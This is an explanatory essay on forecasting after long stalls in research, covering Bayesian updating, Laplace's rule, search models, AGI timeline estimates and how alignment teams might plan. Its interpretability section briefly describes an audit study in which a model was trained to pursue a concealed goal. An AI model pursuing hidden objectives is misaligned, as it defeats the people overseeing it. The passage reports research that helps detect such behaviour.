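A forward-looking test would start with a list of stalled problems chosen without regard to their prospects, such as every benchmark in several fields whose best score had hardly moved in ten years. The organisers would define each sign and each success in advance, have several people score the signs independently, and keep every case on the list until a fixed date, even if it showed no progress. If a sign doubled the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, the study would need about 200 stalls with the sign and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.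 If the sign raised the chance to 40 per cent, about 30 of each would be enough.

Fusion could be one of the first entries, because several of the signs have appeared since 1997. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets are much stronger than those in earlier machines and are made from the same family of ceramics as the superconductor of 1987. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in August 2026, on top of $863 million the year before. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes for the company that SPARC will start up within months and has a design gain above 10. The company has an incentive to sound confident, but its claim is easy to check. A forecaster could record today the chance that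 SPARC exceeds a gain of 1 by the end of 2030 and, as a separate entry, the chance that any fusion plant is supplying electricity to a grid by 2036.

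## How much a period without success should change a forecast

A forecaster estimating the chance that SPARC or fusion electricity will succeed has to decide how much weight to give the decades in which nobody succeeded. Forty years without success should lower the forecast if the goal is far off, raise it if researchers have ruled out most of the wrong approaches, and leave it unchanged if nobody has yet put in enough effort.

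*Bayesian updating* starts with a probability for each possible explanation and multiplies each one by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the example of a red button whose behaviour was decided by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80 per cent chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, only 1 per cent. The first press therefore has a 40.5 per cent chance of making a pop. If it is silent, tails becomes more likely, because silence had a 99 per cent chance after tails and only 20 per cent after heads. The probability of heads falls from 50 to about 17 per cent, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14 per cent.

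### A known yearly chance

The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next year, given that success has not yet come. If the hazard rate is always 5 per cent, about 13 per cent of fields will go forty years without success, and each of those will still have a 5 per cent chance in year 41. A forecaster who already knows the rate has no reason to change the forecast after such a wait, because the wait could only have provided evidence about the rate.

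*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same assumption to AI systems working on long tasks. If a system is equally likely to fail at each step, the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Similarly, if a field's chance of success is constant from year to year and it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in the next fifteen years, it has about a 20 per cent chance in the next five.

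Assuming a constant, known rate makes sense for radioactive decay, because physicists can count huge numbers of atoms. Nobody can know the rate for a problem that hasn't been solved. Davidson points out that a forecaster who assumed a fixed rate would give the same chance of success next year even after 10,000 years of failed effort.

### An unknown yearly chance

If the rate is unknown, the forecaster needs a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates before the waiting starts. A convenient choice is an exponential prior, in which low rates are more likely than high ones. Call the rate λ and give the prior a parameter of 20 years, so that the average rate is one success per 20 years. For any particular rate, the chance of no success in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Averaging this over all the rates gives:

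chance of no success in *T* years = ∫ 20e^(−20λ) × e^(−λ*T*) dλ = 20 / (20 + *T*)

The chance that the first year passes without success is 20/21, so the chance of success that year is 1/21. The chance of forty empty years in a row is 20/60, and the chance of forty-one is 20/61. After forty empty years, the chance that year 41 is also empty is therefore 20/61 divided by 20/60, or 60/61, and the chance of success that year is 1/61.

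The chance of success in the next year has therefore fallen by about two-thirds, from 4.8 to 1.6 per cent. Fields with high success rates mostly succeed early, so a field that has had no success after forty years probably has a low rate. But the chance of success within the next twenty years has only halved, from 50 to 25 per cent.

The 20-year parameter is the prior's *scale*. It is also the time by which the forecaster originally gave success an even chance, since 20/(20 + 20) is one half.

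### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known formula of this kind dates from the eighteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that, before any trials, every chance of success between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *N* trials with *S* successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 1/(*N* + 2) if there have been no successes.

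For yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives exactly the same result as the exponential prior with a scale of one year. It therefore gives a research goal an even chance of success in the first year. Davidson calculates that someone who had applied the rule to AGI in 1956, when the field began, would have given a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years using yearly trials, and 99 per cent using monthly trials.

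The choice of years or months should not matter. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If they keep dividing time into smaller pieces, the answer approaches one half. The general formula is:

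chance of success in the next *t* years, after *T* empty ones = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

So a goal that people have pursued for forty years without success has an even chance of being reached within the next forty. In 1966, seventeen years after Weaver's memorandum on machine translation, the formula would have given an even chance of success by 1983 and about a 75 per cent chance by 2016, the year of Google's neural system. Those forecasts were reasonable, but one case is not enough to test the formula.

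Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. Davidson's example is a building that has stood for a month. The formula gives it an even chance of demolition within another month, although most buildings last for decades. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes the same criticism of a similar rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, and argues that the prior should include any known time scale, such as a human lifespan.

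The scale also determines how much a forecaster should learn from failure.

| Prior's scale | Chance of success in the first 20 years | Chance in the next 20 years, after 40 empty ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 95% | 33% |
| 20 years | 50% | 25% |
| 299 years | 6.3% | 5.6% |

A stall should drastically change the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but it gives someone who expected the work to take centuries little reason to become more pessimistic, because it is almost exactly what they expected.

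How much a forecaster should lower an estimate after a period without success also depends on how confident they were in it. Davidson compares people who all start with a 1/100 chance per year and then see fifty years of failure. Someone who was almost sure of that figure lowers it only to 1/105, while someone who thought the problem was probably either very easy or very hard lowers it to 1/600. An exponential prior gives about 1/150.

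### The letter in the desk

The calculations so far treat each year as another attempt at the same thing. In a search, however, each failure rules out one place. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance of being somewhere else.

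A student in Jerusalem found a simple way to solve the problem. Each drawer has a 10 per cent chance, so the 20 per cent for "somewhere else" can be treated as two more drawers that the searcher cannot open. That makes ten equally likely places, and each drawer found empty removes one.

| Drawers opened | Places left | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
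| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. The chance for the whole desk equals the chance for each unopened drawer multiplied by the number of unopened drawers. After four of the eight drawers turn out to be empty, the chance for each remaining drawer has risen by two-thirds, but only half as many drawers remain.

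As the research methods on a list fail one by one, a sceptic can be right that any method on the list is less likely to work, while an enthusiast can be right that the next one is more likely to work than it seemed before.

People find it hard to judge how a period without success should change their hopes. Falk and colleagues gave 61 university and high-school students two problems each, one about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. One problem asked about long-run hope and the other about short-run hope. Of the 61 students, 35 correctly said that long-run hope falls and 27 that short-run hope rises, but only 12 got both right. None of the students who had to give numbers got all three right.

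In two-thirds of their answers, the students kept one of the original probabilities fixed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty, and others kept the chance for each remaining drawer at 10 per cent. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Several compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of the next baby. They had learned in statistics classes that earlier coin flips don't affect the next one, and they applied this to the desk, where an empty drawer does change the odds.

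Falk and colleagues then drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group of 54 people solved this version, as did more than half, on average, of a later group of 109. But none of these 163 people solved the equivalent bus problem afterwards, so they had not learned a method they could use elsewhere. Forecasting research is even harder, because forecasters don't know how many places there are to look.

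Short-run hope also rises only if the searcher remembers which drawers were empty. If the searcher forgets and picks a drawer at random each time, both hopes fall. After four failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 0.70, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of the groups that kept working on machine translation after 1966 were in a similar position, because they went on writing rules by hand.

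A searcher can also overlook a letter that is there. Suppose a search of the right drawer has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the letter. After four unsuccessful searches, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer has risen only to 0.125, and the chance that it is in any given drawer already searched is still about 0.06. Researchers can overlook a promising approach in the same way, as most did when they gave up on neural networks twice before the approach succeeded.

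Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses which projects to fund in each period, when at most one of the projects can succeed. They prove that if such a search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until success, even though success may never come. Someone may therefore be right to keep funding a search while growing less confident that it will ever succeed.

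### Counting effort instead of years

Counting years gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people worked on AI in 2020, with much better computers. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises this as a major objection to using the rule for AI. The obvious remedy is to count units of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, and assume each unit has the same unknown chance of success.

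Let *E* be all the effort so far and *K* the prior's scale, now the amount of effort by which success originally had an even chance. If total effort doubles every two years, the next two years will contain another *E*. The chance of no success is *K*/(*K* + *E*) after the first *E* and *K*/(*K* + 2*E*) after both. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next two years fail:

chance of failure = (*K* + *E*) / (*K* + 2*E*)

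chance of success = *E* / (*K* + 2*E*)

The chance of success is close to one half if *K* is tiny compared with *E*, and one third if *K* equals *E*. Anyone who originally thought that the effort spent so far would probably be enough should therefore put the chance of success in the next two years between a third and a half, however long the stall has lasted. For someone who expected to need ten times the effort spent so far, the chance is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

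Davidson rejects this way of counting because, as long as effort keeps doubling, even a thousand years of failure would not make the forecaster less confident of success in the next two years. He prefers to count each 1 per cent increase in total effort as one trial, so that a doubling always contains about 70 trials. His reasons are that nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires, and that in many fields each advance takes more work than the last.

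Measuring effort in doublings removes most of the optimism. Suppose effort has doubled every two years for forty years, making twenty doublings, and the prior's scale is ten doublings. The chance of success in the next doubling is 1/(10 + 20 + 1), or about 3 per cent. Counting years with a scale of 20 years gives the same chance for the next two years, because ten doublings take 20 years at this rate. The two methods differ when effort grows faster or slower than the forecaster assumed when setting the scale. If effort began to double every year, the next two years would contain two doublings, and the chance of success in that time would be 2/(10 + 20 + 2), or about 6 per cent.

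Davidson set his prior as if research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year, the rate at which the number of American researchers had grown since 1930. AI research had grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by 11 per cent a year over two decades. In 2021, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 per cent counting calendar years, 8 per cent counting researchers' work and 15 per cent counting the computing power used for the largest AI system. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he considered anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

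The next table applies each way of counting to an imaginary field. In the search, researchers spend ten years on each of eight methods, and there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them works. In both effort rows, total effort doubles every two years.

| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of success in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 40 empty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known rate of 5% a year | 40% | 40% |
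| Unknown rate, scale 20 years | 33% | 14% |
| Search through eight methods | 10% | 17% |
| Units of effort, scale equal to all effort in the 40 years | Under 0.01% | 94% |
| Percentage increases in effort, scale ten doublings | 33% | 14% |

The answers range from 14 to 94 per cent for the same forty years, so the choice of model matters more than accurate arithmetic. A search is the right model only if researchers have a fairly complete list of methods and have tested each one properly. Counting units of effort makes sense if evidence shows that past attempts failed because they were too small. A forecaster who knows only the dates should treat the rate as unknown.

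None of these models includes a measure of the field's progress. Davidson says that if such a measure is rising steadily, extrapolating it is more useful than these models, as it was with the ranks of Go programs. He deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems could do in 2021. Anyone forecasting AGI in late 2026 has much more of this evidence, and it should count for more than the number of years since 1956.

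### An exhausted method or a threshold ahead

A flat headline score is about equally likely whether the method has reached its limit or is still improving but has not reached the level at which the score starts to rise. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs other evidence that is more likely in one than in the other. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*.

Exhaustion is more likely if the component scores are as flat as the headline score despite large increases in data and computing power, or if large and small versions of the system make the same errors. It is also more likely if researchers find that the method would fall short even with every component working perfectly, as with a translation program that has no way to use the size of a toy box. Steady gains on single steps, better results from larger versions and occasional success on the easiest complete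 problems suggest a threshold ahead.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a method is exhausted or that a threshold lies ahead. A laboratory then trains its system on ten times as much data, and the error rate on single steps hardly changes. The forecaster judges that this result had an 80 per cent chance if the method is exhausted and a 20 per cent chance if a threshold lies ahead, perhaps because the new data were poor. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 1 by 4 gives 4 to 1, so the probability of exhaustion rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

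To turn this into a forecast, suppose the chance of success within five years is 30 per cent if a threshold lies ahead and 2 per cent if the method is exhausted, since someone may find another method.

- Before the experiment: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%
- After the disappointing result: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%
- If the error rate had clearly fallen instead: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

One experiment would therefore either halve the forecast or raise it by half, so it is more informative than several more years of a flat headline score. This estimate is weak because the 80 and the 20 are guesses. The signs that preceded earlier breakthroughs could in principle provide better figures, but eight cases are too few.

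### Priors, effort and impossible goals

The prior strongly affects the answer in all these calculations. With trials of one year, Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 ranges from 1.5 per cent for someone who started with a yearly chance of 1/1000 to 12 per cent for someone who started with 1/50. He settled on about 1/300 after looking at comparable goals. In eleven cases where a scientific field achieved something ambitious, the median time was 75 years, though he had to adjust for the list containing only successes. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in each year of research. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of his report, calls the approach useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. Davidson's method avoids part of this problem,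 since a forecaster can instead choose a probability of success within the first fifty or hundred years and work backwards.

A long wait corrects a bad prior only slowly. In a passage reprinted with Falk and colleagues' chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon considered the 56 years from 1956 to 2012. If AI had had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would have been only 0.3 per cent. But such a wait would be unsurprising if the yearly chance were 1 per cent or 0.0001 per cent. A stall is therefore good evidence against imminent success, but it hardly helps distinguish a wait of two hundred years from one of two million. Davidson similarly concludes that a sceptic who gave AGI by 2036 a 1 per cent chance must have thought it extremely hard from the beginning, because the years of failure alone could not have justified so low a figure.

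Effort is also hard to measure. Estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers range from 3 to 21 per cent a year in Davidson's sources, depending on whether they are based on counts of people, papers or conference attendance. With his preferred prior, that range gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 3 to 11 per cent. Total effort can also be the wrong thing to measure. For most of the period from 1969 to 2012, most AI researchers were not working on neural networks, so counting everyone's work would greatly overstate how hard people had tried the method that succeeded.

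The exponential prior and Laplace's rule both imply that success will come eventually if people keep trying, but some goals are impossible. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that "always" and "never" may deserve extra weight from the start. Suppose a forecaster gives impossibility a 20 per cent chance and otherwise uses the exponential prior with a scale of 20 years. Forty years without success are certain if the goal is impossible and have a one-in-three chance if it is possible. After those 40 years, the probability of impossibility rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3), or 43 per cent, and the chance of success in the next year falls from 3.8 to 0.9 per cent. With Davidson's prior of 1/300 a year, the 64 years without AGI to 2020 raise the probability of impossibility only from 20 to 23 per cent, because that prior already made such a long wait likely.

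## What a stall should change in alignment work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Its methods must be ready before the systems that need them, so its timetable depends on how fast other researchers advance AI capabilities. Safety researchers may finish too late if they wrongly expect a long stall, or give up slow work that would have mattered more if they wrongly expect a breakthrough.

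### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the compromise of waiting for a clear sign in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded to the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so everyone can leave without embarrassment.

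He predicted that only AGI itself would have this effect, because people could dispute every earlier sign. Most researchers judge the distance to a goal by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident long forecasts were well founded. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that no program would score 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score had risen from 50 to 60 per cent to about 70 per cent. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a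 smaller margin.

### The Wrights, Fermi and Rutherford

The essay's three historical examples are less simple than they look there.

In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He made that remark after a bad season in which their glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured wing shapes themselves, and their 1902 glider flew well. So a year before their first powered flight, they had an intermediate measure of progress that was clearly improving, though almost nobody else was following it.

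The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that early in 1939 his colleague Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, put the chance at 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Yudkowsky describes Fermi's estimate as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The forecast was not clearly bad, since events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, and Fermi tested it within months. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but Yudkowsky admits that he did not keep the citation.

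Ernest Rutherford said in September 1933 that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky presents this as a remark about fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms, and he was right that these would use more energy than they released, because most of the particles missed. He made the same mistake as Lighthill, extending a sound judgement of one method to the whole goal. Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases the particles that break up the next.

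All three men made their remarks before a success, so we can't tell from these examples how often such remarks are wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years. He goes too far when he says that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, since Go programmers made them four or five years ahead by extending a trend line.

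### Two replies

Katja Grace answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), arguing that the fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AI. People often ignore real alarms, and groups can start to move without one, for instance when a respected member speaks up or a few people leave.

Events since then support parts of both views. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explanatory article, lists chess, Go and the Turing test among the milestones that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has passed them without wide agreement about what they meant. Yet it became respectable to worry even without an agreed signal. By mid-2026, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

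The other reply is that progress is continuous enough to give warning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before AI transforms the economy, slightly weaker AI will already have large effects. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If he is right, people can watch measurements and do not need an alarm.

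Continuity does not guarantee much time, however, and a steady trend gives warning only while tests can still measure it. In March 2026 Christiano wrote that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI was not coming soon, and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Wiblin quotes this passage in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and explains one reason for the lack of indicators. The non-profit METR estimates the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. By July 2026 the best systems often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of standard tasks hard enough to measure them.

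### For and against relaxing

Someone who sees a stall has good reasons to slow down. Some alignment research, such as developing a theory or training new researchers, takes five years or more and is worthless if abandoned halfway. People who expect a breakthrough next year tend to patch the current models, and the patches may not suit later designs.

False alarms also damage credibility. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected the prediction to have clearly proved false by the middle of 2027. If he is right, sceptics will be able to cite the failure for years, as they did with Simon and Newell's forecast about chess.

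One reason not to relax during a stall is that progress may be hidden. Another is that a year of unnecessary preparation wastes money, while a missing safeguard could lead to irreversible harm. Yudkowsky adds that postponing can become a habit. In his institute's early days, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which astronomers spot aliens due to land in thirty years. Anyone who proposes to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what has to start when, which would show that the delay has a reason.

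### When a lower probability should change a plan

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. Suppose a laboratory would lose 100 units if a breakthrough came within three years while it was unprepared. For 1 unit, it can buy a safeguard that would halve the loss, such as a tested procedure for shutting down a misbehaving system. If *p* is the chance of a breakthrough in that time, the safeguard saves 50*p* units on average, so it is worth buying whenever *p* is above 2 per cent.

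The laboratory also has one research team. Quick work on current models would save 30 units if the breakthrough came within three years and nothing otherwise. Slow work would save 10 units if it came later and nothing otherwise. Quick work is better when

30*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 25 per cent.

| Chance of a breakthrough within three years | Safeguard, after its cost | Quick work | Slow work |
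| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 20% | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1% | −0.5 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

If a stall lowers the chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the laboratory should still buy the safeguard, but it should move the team to slow work. A fall from 16 to 7.6 per cent, like the one after the disappointing experiment in the previous section, more than halves the chance but would change neither decision, because it crosses neither break-even point.

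The benefit of moving people must also exceed the loss from retraining them. If retraining the team loses 3 units, a fall to 20 per cent does not justify a move, because slow work is then only 2 units better.

All these values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that very high stakes do not settle every choice. A possible loss a thousand times larger would justify the safeguard at a far lower probability, but if the savings from quick and slow work grew in the same proportion, the threshold for choosing between them would still be 25 per cent.

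### How safety researchers moved their dates

Safety researchers' forecasts moved in both directions within about a year. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He cut this to about 15 per cent in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

He did not think progress had stopped. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he had thought it quite likely that progress would accelerate much more, with horizons reaching eight hours by then, and that had not happened.

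The next few models beat Greenblatt's expectations twice in a row, and in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he raised the figure to just under 30 per cent. He had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. In such projects the AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. He had expected time horizons on this kind of work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the ratio at around twenty.

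Greenblatt's first update divided his odds by about 1.9 and his second multiplied them by about 2.3, so the two nearly cancelled out. A laboratory that used his forecasts with a break-even point of 25 per cent, and ignored the cost of moving, would have switched its team to slow work and back within a year.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Forecast in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
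| Ryan Greenblatt | AI can automate all AI research by the end of 2028 | 25%, then 15% in 2025 | Just under 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder, median date | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder, median date | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both men had shortened their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from three-year to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

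Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, spent the end of 2025 preparing a video on why experts' AGI timelines were getting longer, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it. By July 2026 he had shortened his own timeline by about a year. He still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s, because AI remained poor at messy work. An AI managing a café in Stockholm, for example, ordered 120 eggs that the kitchen had no way to cook, and ran the bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

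Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Several systems got perfect scores at that summer's mathematics olympiad, but none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She did not think the faster progress obliged her to raise her probabilities for more extreme events, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those are also easier for AI.

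These shifts are not independent pieces of evidence, because Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wiblin all draw on METR's graph, and Wiblin and the AI Futures Project also draw on Greenblatt's work. Greenblatt calls his own numbers unstable. Still, he and Cotra recorded their numbers beforehand, so anyone can check how far off they were.

### Plans that do not depend on reading the stall

A laboratory can avoid some of this whiplash by deciding in advance which result would trigger which action. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, led to action without requiring anyone to agree on how near AGI was. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities triggered tighter security, and the company could then run Astra only in more secure research environments.

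In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving to other models. A condition that restricts one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole.

Conditions need to be measurable, and the best candidates for measures are intermediate scores for AI research itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Greenblatt found this kind of judgement most lacking when he tried to automate safety projects, so a rise in this score would mean more than another rise in the amount of code Claude writes.

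In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on the first of these.

| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
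| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete without help | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| OpenAI | The same, four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |

OpenAI's averages cover a wide range of estimated success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Anthropic's index relies on the company's own product, Claude, as judge. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI divided the work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation.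 That copy found no work in which AI operated entirely alone.

Measures of agent use, code and experiments can rise much faster than research progresses. In September OpenAI warned that its overall progress would probably not keep pace with its own such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

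Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent as long, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.6. Even instant coding would give a factor of less than 1.7, because the other tasks and the wait for computing power would take as long as before. A company can therefore truthfully report a huge increase in code and a small change in progress.

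The baseline used to measure a speedup also matters. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In November AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Both can be true because the comparison with the previous year also includes any speedup from buying more chips and hiring more people.

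That independent finding came from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For now, outsiders can track the direction of these measures better than their size.

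### Sparse autoencoders as a stall within alignment

Alignment research can also stall, possibly while the systems it is meant for keep improving. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". One of the clearest recent setbacks was in interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to untangle them. It takes the list of numbers *x* at one point in the model and describes it with a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. It then rebuilds the list from those features alone. If *x̂* is the rebuilt list, training reduces this total:

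(squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

The first part rewards accuracy. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for one idea. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

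In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested whether the autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, including kinds unlike the training examples. A *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, did better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team thought the field had invested too much in the method, but kept it as one tool among several.

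The usual defence of an abandoned method, that its rival has had years of tuning, held for neural networks in speech recognition but is weak for autoencoders. Their rival, the linear probe, is about the simplest method available, and several well-funded teams had already spent more than a year improving autoencoders.

A better objection is to the choice of test. A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, and alignment researchers also worry about behaviour that nobody has thought to label. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a more relevant exercise, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data,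 so the result does not show that they needed autoencoders.

It is also unclear whether the method lacks an input that will soon be plentiful, as neural networks did in 2003. Millions of features are too many for people to inspect, and AI systems could take over much of that work. Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt's agents could already complete pieces of straightforward safety research that would take a person a day to a few weeks. But more labour will not help if the dictionary leaves out important features. Researchers could check for this by measuring how far the method trails linear probes on a task at several dictionary sizes. If the gap stays the same as the dictionary grows tenfold, the method is probably close to its limit for that task.

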